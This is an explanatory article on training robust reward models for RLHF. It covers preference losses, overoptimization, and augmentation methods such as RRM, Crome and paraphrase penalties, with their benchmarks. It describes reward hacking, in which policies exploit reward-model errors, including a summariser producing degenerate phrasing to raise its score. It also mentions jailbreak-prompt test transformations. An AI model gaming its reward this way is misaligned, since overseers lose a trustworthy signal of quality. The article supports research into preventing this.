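# Counterfactual and adversarial data augmentation for training robust reward models

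## How reward models learn from comparisons and how policies exploit them

Developers of language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained against one tends to exploit them, so its scores rise while the quality of its answers stays the same or falls.

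Counterfactual and adversarial data augmentation are attempts to fix a reward model by changing its training data. Counterfactual augmentation adds pairs of answers that differ in one chosen respect, so that a misleading pattern in the original data no longer holds. Adversarial augmentation searches for poor answers that the reward model scores highly and adds them as rejected examples. Researchers disagree about how much these additions make a reward model more reliable and how much they only replace some mistakes with others.

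### From a comparison to a score

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$ and two answers, one labelled chosen ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) released 64,832 such comparisons for a summarising task. Labellers looked at a Reddit post and two summaries of it and picked the better summary. The reward model was a language model that could already write summaries, with an added layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$.

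No labeller ever supplied such a number, so training has to infer it from the choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

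$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If both answers score the same, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is better is one half, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the scores is proportional to the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change it, which is one reason to expect that a few well-targeted extra pairs could make a difference in a much larger dataset.

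A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each answer separately. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) build such a model from an ordinary language model. The input lists the prompt, answer A and answer B, and the probability that the next token is "A" is the preference. They randomly flip the order of the answers so that position carries no information. This design is more flexible than the Bradley-Terry model, which is a special case of it. However, a model that scores one answer at a time is easier to use because it can rank any number of answers with one pass per answer.

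### Two ways of using the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

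The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model from before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In typical implementations, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy receives the score once, at the end of the answer, and the penalty at each token.

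Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already given the second reason, treating the reward model as valid only within a certain range.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. The pressure on the reward model grows slowly with N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\mathrm{KL} = \log N - (N-1)/N$ for the divergence from the starting policy, which gives about 3.2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for N = 64 and only about 10 for N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning uses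 far more KL for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Still, best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, and a reward model that works under best-of-64 may still fail in a long training run.

### Why the loss cannot separate causes from companions

Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model could then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens and ignoring the prompt. Length here is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with preference in the data but does not make an answer better.

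They also prove that ordinary training cannot always tell such a feature from a cause, and a simplified version of the argument fits in a few lines. Let $s$ be the difference in real quality between two answers and $a$ the difference in length. Labellers care only about quality and pick the first answer with probability $\sigma(bs)$. If length tracks quality exactly in the data, so that $a = ks$, then for any number $c$

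$$\sigma(bs) = \sigma\big((b - ck)\,s + c\,a\big)$$

A model with $c = 0$ ignores length and a model with a large $c$ relies heavily on it, yet both predict the same probabilities and so have the same loss on every pair. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Real correlations have exceptions, which favour the right model, but when exceptions are rare the overall loss favours it only weakly.

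The example does not depend on careless labelling. Reward models can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes as a fundamental problem. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add a practical difficulty: an answer has many spurious features, mostly unknown, and comparatively few attributes that make it good, such as factuality and relevance.

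### What optimisation does to a small error

A reward model's reliance on length may do little harm on answers like those in the training set, but it becomes a problem when a policy optimises the score. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may extend the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds, and the policy will write answers that long if that raises its score. Gao and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Selecting the highest-scoring answers systematically favours those the model overrates as well as those that are good, and a wider search finds more of the overrated ones. Human annotators can cover only a small part of what a policy might write, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation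 that reward models often give high scores to poor answers outside that part.

Human labels were too expensive for measuring the effect in detail, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and trained smaller "proxy" models on comparisons it had labelled. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the larger model's score, which they treated as the true score, first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the best-of-N results followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}} d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}})$. The reinforcement-learning results followed $d(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$, with separately fitted coefficients. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the true score reached at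 a given distance, though the team warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings. This suggests that the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

Collecting more ordinary comparisons yields slow gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. When data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising $M$ to its fourth power. Their theory assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards to choose the pairs. An adversary that searches for the model's current mistakes does use such knowledge, so the bound does not directly apply to targeted pairs.

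### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the answer, or while making it worse. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by heavily over-optimising a summarising policy against an early reward model. One Reddit post was from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in an obscene plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate who kept a guest's rent used much the same phrases. The summaries still conveyed the gist, but at this degree of optimisation the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

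Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Across all possible policies, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that order policies exactly as the true reward does. Nearly every learned reward model is therefore hackable, and as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, the label does not indicate whether the policy that training actually produces does well or badly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more usable test. Their proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this standard, a policy that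 only pads its answers, without lowering their quality, has not hacked the proxy, although its rising score is not evidence of improvement.

### Changing the pairs

Some remedies change the reward model's architecture, for instance by giving length its own output. Others change the policy's objective. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, propose replacing the KL penalty with a different measure of divergence. Data augmentation changes the training pairs and keeps the architecture and the policy's objective the same.

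In the length example, labelling two answers of equal quality but different length as a tie sets the target probability to one half. Then $s = 0$ but $a \neq 0$, so the model fits the label only if $\sigma(ca) = 1/2$, which forces $c$ to zero. In this idealised model, one such pair determines $c$, which any number of ordinary pairs left undetermined. But the tie resolves the ambiguity only for length. Any other feature that still correlates with quality in the data remains as ambiguous as before, which is why some suspect that augmentation shifts the problem to other features.

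New pairs come from rewriting existing answers and from searching for exploits. Srivastava and colleagues have a language model improve or degrade one attribute of an existing answer while changing as little else as possible. The instruction determines which answer in the resulting counterfactual pair is labeled as better. A variant that takes less compute moves existing answers, unedited, to prompts they do not address. Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy to produce adversarial examples, which are poor answers that the reward model scores highly, and add them to the training data as rejected answers. Leading reward models gave high scores to text without punctuation, among other things.

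Rewriting answers to create training data requires deciding beforehand what makes an answer good or which features mislead. An adversarial search can find faults that nobody anticipated, but something other than the reward model under attack has to confirm that the answers it finds are poor. With either method, labeling errors carry over into the retrained reward model.

### The benchmarks

Researchers can test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of labelled answers, called an audit distribution, or they can train a policy against it and judge the result. Bukharin and colleagues consider the time until reward hacking sets in to be the only known reliable measure of robustness, but measuring it takes a lot of compute. Fixed benchmarks take much less, and three of them recur in work on augmentation.

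The most widely used benchmark for reward models is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which combines existing datasets with some new material. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Category | What the pairs contrast | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | A good answer and a clearly weaker one, in open-ended conversation | 358 |
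| Chat-Hard | Answers of similar quality, and answers that look good but miss the instruction | 456 |
| Safety | Refusing and complying: 490 prompts that call for refusal, 250 that only sound dangerous | 740 |
| Reasoning | Correct and faulty solutions: 447 in maths, 984 in code across six programming languages | 1,431 |

Every item in a category counts equally, except that Reasoning gives extra weight to maths so that maths and code each contribute half. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports the overall score as the plain mean of the four category scores. The original score also included a fifth section of older test sets at half weight, so overall scores from different papers do not always match. Small changes in a category score may also reflect sampling error, which depends on the category's size and is about two percentage points for a model that gets about 70% of Chat-Hard right.

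In RewardBench's maths items, the chosen answer always puts the result in a LaTeX box and the rejected answer always puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could score well on this spurious feature alone. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swaps the two formats as one of 28 transformations of RewardBench items, none of which should change which answer ranks higher. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation or wrapping the text in quotation marks. Others imitate natural noise with paraphrases, typing errors, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects, for instance by adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the faulty one.

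The main measure is the drop in ranking accuracy after a transformation. It is averaged over individual items, so its figures are not directly comparable with RewardBench scores. A weak model has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop can be interpreted only together with the remaining accuracy.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can pick the better answer regardless of style. It has 129 items in chat, 228 in code, 529 in maths and 441 in safety. In most items the same language model wrote both answers, so the difference between them does not come from one model being stronger than the other. Each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the three accuracy scores calculated from these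 comparisons. "Hard" accuracy covers those in which the chosen answer has the plainer style, "normal" those in which the styles match, and "easy" those in which the chosen answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that scored responses only on length and formatting would get nearly all the easy comparisons right, about half of the normal ones and almost none of the hard ones. Training it to penalize long answers regardless of content would reverse the pattern, so a gain in hard accuracy has to be considered alongside the change in easy accuracy.

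## Augmentation against unknown spurious features: swapped answers and causal rewrites

Training a reward model on pairs of long and short answers labelled as ties can stop it from favouring length, but only if someone already suspects that length is a problem. Some researchers doubt that correcting suspected features one at a time will ever be enough. They prefer to add pairs that teach the model to recognise what makes an answer good and ignore everything else, without specifying what it should ignore.

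### Why a list of biases stays incomplete

With limited preference data, many properties of answers correlate with the labels by accident. Liu and colleagues mention length, bold type, bullet points, emoji and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:", and add that some spurious features are not observable. Correcting for the familiar ones leaves the rest in place. Srivastava and colleagues instead target the attributes that make an answer good, which are comparatively few and may be easier to list.

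Tests of existing reward models support this view. Wu and colleagues applied the reWordBench transformations to ten of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench. Swapping the two answer formats in maths problems, a LaTeX box and an "Answer" heading, could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A list of likely biases drawn up in advance would be unlikely to include this formatting difference. In many cases, a transformation pushed a model's accuracy below chance. Among the seven models that output a score, the most accurate lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

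A fixed list of spurious features also does not account for the prompt. If a user asks for a table, formatting is part of what makes the answer good, and a reward model trained to ignore formatting everywhere would misjudge that answer. When Srivastava and colleagues built their training pairs around five commonly spurious features (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice) instead of qualities chosen for each prompt, average RewardBench accuracy was 4.6 points lower. This result is weaker evidence against repairs aimed at a known bias, since those would normally label such differences as ties, and this experiment apparently did not.

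Augmentation methods that don't list the spurious features need another source of information about quality. RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses relevance to the prompt, which it gets from the existing dataset. Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, relies on a language model's assessment of what a good answer needs.

### Swapped answers: RRM

RRM (robust reward model) starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which. The prompt and the two answers determine $S$, the extent to which one answer serves the prompt better than the other. The two answers alone determine $A$, which includes every difference between them that is unrelated to the prompt, such as length or a stock phrase. $S$ influences the preference label, but ordinary training data is not always enough to determine whether $A$ does too.

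Putting the same two answers under a different prompt would help separate $S$ from $A$, because it changes only $S$. If a reward model still prefers the same answer, its preference does not depend on how well that answer serves the prompt. Ordinary datasets contain no such cases, because both answers in a pair respond to the prompt they appear under.

Liu and colleagues create these cases without writing any new text. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt acquires four answers from two other prompts alongside its own two. Six answers make 15 possible pairs, one of which is the original preference pair. The other 14 get their labels from two rules:

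- If only one of the answers belongs to the prompt, it wins. This gives eight pairs.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie. This gives six pairs.

Under these rules, even an answer that people rejected ranks above an answer to a different prompt. Liu and colleagues justify this by assuming that rejected answers are still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote them for the prompt in question.

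In the eight preference pairs added per prompt, each answer in the dataset is chosen as often as it is rejected. Under its own prompt, an answer beats four swapped answers, so it is chosen four times. The two shuffles also place it under two other prompts, where it loses to both of the original answers, so it is rejected four times. Any property of the answers alone, such as length or style, is therefore exactly as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones in the added pairs, even if nobody has thought of that property.

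The original pairs stay in the data, so some imbalance remains. Suppose a feature occurs in a share $p_w$ of the originally chosen answers and a share $p_l$ of the originally rejected ones. In the augmented data, including the original pairs, it occurs in $(5p_w + 4p_l)/9$ of the chosen answers and $(4p_w + 5p_l)/9$ of the rejected ones. The gap shrinks from $p_w - p_l$ to $(p_w - p_l)/9$.

To test this, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones. In preference pairs where only one answer has the phrase, that answer is always the chosen one before the swaps, but it would be the chosen one in only about 56% of such pairs afterward. They then sampled fresh answers, added the phrase to some at random and had each reward model select the best. The RRM model selected answers with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward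 model trained on the same contaminated data.

The training set includes only some of the 14 added pairs, because many are too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the added pairs and kept those where its predicted probability missed the target by at least 0.2. The target is 1 or 0 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie. This expanded the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, which implies that the ordinary model was this far off on about a third of the pairs it checked. Ties probably account for many of these, since a model trained only on decisive pairs is unlikely to predict 0.5.

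This filter upsets the exact balance, but in a useful direction. A reward model that favours length will make most of its mistakes on pairs where the wrong answer is longer, and the filter keeps those pairs. The chosen answer was longer in around 60% of the original pairs. In the RRM training set, the split was much closer to even, and chosen answers were slightly shorter than rejected ones on average.

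Liu and colleagues also offer a proposition: with the added pairs in the training data, no causal arrow runs from $A$ to the label. Their proof observes that such an arrow would contradict the independence relations from which they built the pairs. That is a claim about how the labels arise, and it does not settle what a network will learn from them. A reward model could, for instance, learn the following rule:

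$$r(x,y) = R(x,y)\,\big[M + b\,s(x,y) + c\,a(y)\big]$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the answer addresses the prompt and 0 otherwise, $s$ is quality, $a$ is length and $M$ is a large constant. For any value of $c$, two swapped answers both score zero, so the model fits the tie, and an answer that belongs to the prompt scores higher than a swapped one. The added pairs therefore do not rule out a preference for length among relevant answers, which are mostly what a policy in training will produce. A tie between two answers that both address the prompt would force $c$ to zero.

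Networks may well not learn such a rule, since ignoring length altogether could be easier. Srivastava and colleagues provide some evidence from 1,105 RewardBench items in which the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. An ordinary reward model ranked 65.3% of them correctly and an RRM model 68.6%. This improvement is small for a method that nearly eliminates the length imbalance in the training data.

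### Rewriting one quality at a time: Crome

Srivastava and colleagues consider RRM's comparisons coarse, because telling a relevant answer from an irrelevant one gives a reward model little practice in telling a good relevant answer from a slightly worse one. Their method, Crome (causally robust reward modeling), adds pairs that differ in a single quality. Most of its five steps appear in a published example in which a user asks for a table with two potential causes of global warming.

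First, a language model receives the prompt with both answers and lists five mutually exclusive attributes that matter, with weights that sum to one. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the global-warming question, it gave accuracy 0.3, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.2, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.1. In a further request, the model breaks each attribute into five concrete elements that raise or lower it, such as explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat.

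Next, the same model rewrites the answers. It improves the rejected answer and degrades the chosen answer, one attribute at a time, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged. In this example, degrading accuracy produced a table in which greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and degrading completeness left the description cells empty. A verification step then checks each rewrite. Nine of the ten passed. The rewrite meant to make the rejected answer more concise failed, and it had also removed the table's header row.

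Even the successful rewrites changed more than one attribute. The version with degraded clarity lost the sentences that explained how each cause leads to warming, so it was also shorter and less complete. The version with improved accuracy was longer. A reward model trained only on pairs like these could learn to favor longer answers, the error these pairs are supposed to remove.

The third step addresses this with tie pairs. Crome takes two answers to the same question, places them under an unrelated question and labels them equally good. Another published example puts two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, an English Renaissance comedy, under a question about two serial cable standards. The pairs come from both the original dataset and the new rewrites. If making an answer clearer tends to make it longer, the long and short versions also appear as a tie under a question where clarity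 about the original subject has no value.

These ties have the same gap as RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has wrongly learned to reward bullet points. They say the ties teach it to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, but such a model still rewards bullet points in relevant answers.

The fourth step filters the new pairs with a baseline reward model trained on the original data. As in RRM, the filter keeps a pair if the baseline's probability is more than 0.2 from the target. If a rewrite should beat the original, the filter drops the pair when the baseline gives the rewrite a 95% chance of winning and keeps it at 70%. It drops a tie at 60% and keeps one at 85%. The original data had about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Adding rewrites and ties brought the total to 21 times that number, and checking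 and filtering reduced it to 3.5 times. However, the filter cannot distinguish a baseline's mistake from a wrong label. If a supposed improvement made the answer worse, a good baseline would disagree with the label and the filter would keep the pair, so the method relies heavily on the verification step to catch wrong labels.

Finally, the reward model trains on everything together. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores in a pair, it minimises

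$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{original and rewritten pairs}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{tie pairs}} \ell_{\text{tie}}(\Delta)$$

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(\Delta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The first sum is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalises any difference between the scores of tied answers, and Srivastava and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 1. Both the first version of their paper and the ICLR 2026 version have a minus sign in front of $\lambda$. This must be a mistake, because $\ell_{\text{tie}}$ already includes a minus sign, and subtracting $\ell_{\text{tie}}$ would reward the model for scoring tied answers as differently as possible.

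If two tied answers get the same score, both logarithms equal $\log 0.5$ and the loss is 0.693, its minimum. If either answer scores two points higher than the other, the predicted probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.127 + 2.127) = 1.127$. The gradient with respect to the score difference $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is zero for equal scores and 0.38 for a difference of two, so training pulls the scores together until they match.

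### Crome's theorem and its assumptions

The first version of the paper gives a theorem on why rewriting good qualities should protect against unidentified spurious features. Srivastava and colleagues model an answer as a list of yes-or-no attributes, $k$ of them causal and $\ell$ spurious. The true reward depends only on the causal attributes and their pairwise combinations, and most of its coefficients are zero. The learned reward may use any attribute, including products of causal and spurious ones. An ideal rewrite flips one causal attribute and holds the other causal attributes fixed. The spurious attributes also stay fixed, because causal attributes do not affect them.

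Under these assumptions, they fit the learned reward to the true reward differences in $m$ rewritten pairs, choosing the solution whose coefficients have the smallest total size. With high probability, the error in the coefficients is at most of the order of

$$\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1\left(\frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true coefficients that remain after setting aside the largest ones, whose number is proportional to $k$. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm. Squaring $\ell$ roughly doubles that logarithm, so about twice as many pairs would compensate. If this carried over to real reward models, nobody would need to know which spurious features exist.

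Several of the assumptions fail for real text. Accuracy and clarity come in degrees. Rewrites are not ideal counterfactuals, as the failed attempt at conciseness shows. Training data records which answer is better, but not the true difference in reward. The most doubtful assumption is that spurious attributes stay fixed. Srivastava and colleagues reject it elsewhere in the paper, where they say that some spurious features change along with causal ones and give this as their reason for adding ties.

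Even if the assumptions hold, the rewritten pairs contain no information about the direct effect of length on the score when length never changes between an answer and its rewrite. The coefficient for length is zero only because the fitting method is biased toward small coefficients. Crome's reward models also train on the original pairs, where length varies and predicts the label. The theorem covers neither these pairs nor the tie pairs.

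The constants also make the bound too loose to give a usable guarantee for Crome at its actual size. The proof sets aside fewer than $k/80$ coefficients, and with the full constants the first term of the bound is $4\sqrt{2} \cdot 4/k$. For the five attributes that Crome names per question, this means setting aside none and allowing an error of about 4.5 times the summed size of all the true coefficients, which is worse than guessing zero for every coefficient. The theorem still gives a reason to expect slow growth with the number of spurious features. The ICLR version drops the theorem and lists formal guarantees as future work.

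### Crome on reWordBench

The main evidence for Crome is therefore experimental. Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the description, with 23 transformations. They used it to compare three reward models trained from Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model. In the pairwise setting, average accuracy after transformation was about 60% for an ordinary reward model, 64% for RRM and 73% for Crome. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 transformations, although its training data contained none of them.

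Crome beat RRM by an average of 9.1 points and a median of 5.6, but the gain varied widely between transformations. Four transformations, with gains of 24.5 to 50.7 points, account for nearly three quarters of the net total. Three of them add a jailbreak prompt, a text meant to make a model abandon its safety rules, and the fourth swaps the maths formats. Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM when the chosen and rejected programs were each appended to the other as code that never runs. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, it did 19.8 points better than RRM on that transformation. Across three starting models and two types of reward model, the average gain ranged from 3.0 to 9.1 points.

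Accuracy after a transformation also depends on both how accurate the reward model was beforehand and how much the transformation hurt it. Crome scores higher than RRM on the untransformed items too. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench in the pairwise setting, compared with 21.5% for RRM and 21.8% for the ordinary model. For reward models that score one answer at a time, the losses were 18.8%, 20.8% and 19.8%, respectively. So Crome is somewhat less sensitive to the transformations, but much of its lead on reWordBench comes from its higher accuracy before them.

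On the 1,105 items in which the correct answer is shorter, Crome ranked 83.1% correctly, compared with 68.6% for RRM. Part of this gap, too, may come from better judgement of maths and safety rather than less reliance on length. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback itself, where the old correlations still hold, Crome was slightly less accurate than RRM (74.0% against 75.2%), as expected of a model that has stopped using some of those correlations.

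The amount of training data does not explain Crome's advantage. RRM stayed at about 64.5% on reWordBench when given 25% or 50% more training pairs, and Crome stayed at 73% when trained on a third fewer. Better data narrows the gap. With 20,000 prompts from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset, the ordinary reward model reached 76.4%, RRM 79.7% and Crome 81.6%.

The quality of the rewriting model makes a large difference. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome's average fell from 73.1% to 67.9%. Crome still did better than RRM on 18 of the 23 transformations, but it lost more than half of its average gain. They take this as a sign that the method's strength comes from its causal design and not only from the rewriter's knowledge. The remaining gain supports this view, as does the fact that Crome's reward models beat both rewriting models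 when those judged RewardBench answers directly. However, the size of the drop suggests that much of the gain comes from the rewriter.

### Which ties work best

Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of tie pair, each added to the same kind of rewrites. Paraphrase ties pair an answer with a reworded version of itself. Aligned ties pair the chosen answer with the rejected one after the language model has rewritten the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its own style. The table gives the gain over RRM in percentage points.

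| Ties added to the rewrites | reWordBench | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | +9.2 | +3.5 |
| Unrelated question (Crome's standard design) | +8.1 | +5.4 |
| Paraphrase | +9.9 | +3.3 |
| Aligned | +12.5 | +3.4 |
| Unrelated question and aligned, in equal parts | +11.3 | +4.6 |

The paper's figures contradict its claim that every kind of tie improved on rewrites alone. On reWordBench, which is meant to measure robustness, the standard ties did slightly worse than no ties. They did best on RewardBench, where the paraphrase and aligned ties made almost no difference.

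This pattern would be expected if reward models learn to ignore style only in irrelevant answers. A model can fit ties under an unrelated question while still rewarding style in relevant answers, but it cannot fit aligned ties or paraphrase ties that way, because both compare two answers to the question the user asked. The comparison is a single experiment, and the difference between paraphrase ties and no ties is too small to mean much. Still, aligned ties beat the standard design by 4.4 points on the most directly relevant benchmark. RRM's ties, which also pair irrelevant answers, seem to contribute little as well. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the policies they trained against the reward model hardly changed.

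Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless prefer the unrelated question because it requires no rewriting, which could introduce errors into an answer's content. With aligned ties, they found that the rewritten answer only approximately matched the better one, and that some aspects of style changed along with the content.

### Similar scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. They agree that nobody can enumerate all the ways in which inputs might differ from the training data, and they conclude that a single, very general kind of variation may be enough. They use paraphrases. Llama-3-70B-instruct rewords each answer $y$ in the training set as $\tilde{y}$, and the reward model learns to give both versions similar scores. Their dataset, HelpSteer2, provides a quality score $q$ for each answer where others record only a preference, so the loss is a squared error with an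 added penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - q)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2\big]$$

Ordinary augmentation would give the paraphrase the same target score, with the loss $(r(x,y)-q)^2 + (r(x,\tilde{y})-q)^2$. Suppose the target is 3 and the reward model gives the original 2.5 and the paraphrase 3.5. The ordinary loss is 0.5, the same as if both versions had scored 2.5. The penalised loss puts far more weight on consistency than on a small error in the score. With $\alpha = 10$, as in the main experiments, it is 10.25 when the scores are 2.5 and 3.5, but 0.25 when both are 2.5.

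The table shows accuracy before and after the reWordBench transformations, for an ordinary reward model and for one trained with the penalty.

| Category | Ordinary: before | Ordinary: after | With penalty: before | With penalty: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

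The drop in accuracy shrank in every category, by about half in Chat and Chat-Hard. Ordinary augmentation with the same paraphrases reduced it by less. But the penalised model's starting accuracy was also lower in every category. In Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, 3.1 of which came from the lower starting point. In Safety, the penalised model was less accurate both before and after the drop. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because HelpSteer2 lacks safety examples.

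Most of the improvement was on transformations other than paraphrasing. In Chat-Hard, the drop on paraphrased items barely changed (from 6.6 to 6.4 points), while the drop on all the others shrank from 17.1 to 8.9. In Reasoning, the paraphrase drop rose slightly. A stronger penalty also helped with a transformation that has little to do with paraphrasing, which places the chosen answer before the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. This supports the idea that a general remedy can reduce unknown biases. It also suggests that the penalty works by making the reward model less sensitive to any change in wording, and such a model may miss small changes that matter.

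Srivastava and colleagues object that a paraphrase can alter the content of an answer as well as its style. If rewording drops a qualification or blurs a technical term, the penalty teaches the reward model to ignore that change. They add that paraphrases do not reflect the more complicated variation that a reward model encounters in use. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases are not guaranteed to preserve meaning, and rely on a small manual check. The objection about content also applies to Crome's own rewrites, which depend on a language model changing one quality and leaving the others alone. A faulty rewrite can even teach the reward model to prefer the worse answer.

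### Causal decomposition

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also try to tie the score to the prompt, but without adding pairs. They measure how well an answer fits its prompt and build that measurement into the loss. They train a decoder, a small network that tries to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. For each of 20,000 prompts, its training data has four answers from different sources. What the four have in common should reflect the prompt, while differences in length or tone should cancel out.

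The decoder's error $e$ is small when the answer reveals a lot about the prompt. For a chosen answer $c$ and a rejected answer $j$, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_c - r_j) + k\,(e_c - e_j)\big)$$

where $k$ is a constant that sets the strength of the adjustment. If the chosen answer fits the prompt better, the added term is negative and the reward model has to separate the two scores more widely. If the rejected answer fits better, a smaller separation is enough, so a preference that seems to have little to do with the prompt has less influence on training.

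In a test on 300 answers, the decoder gave the original a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues read this as a sign that the decoder measures something separate from human preference. The result also means that the decoder cannot replace the preference labels.

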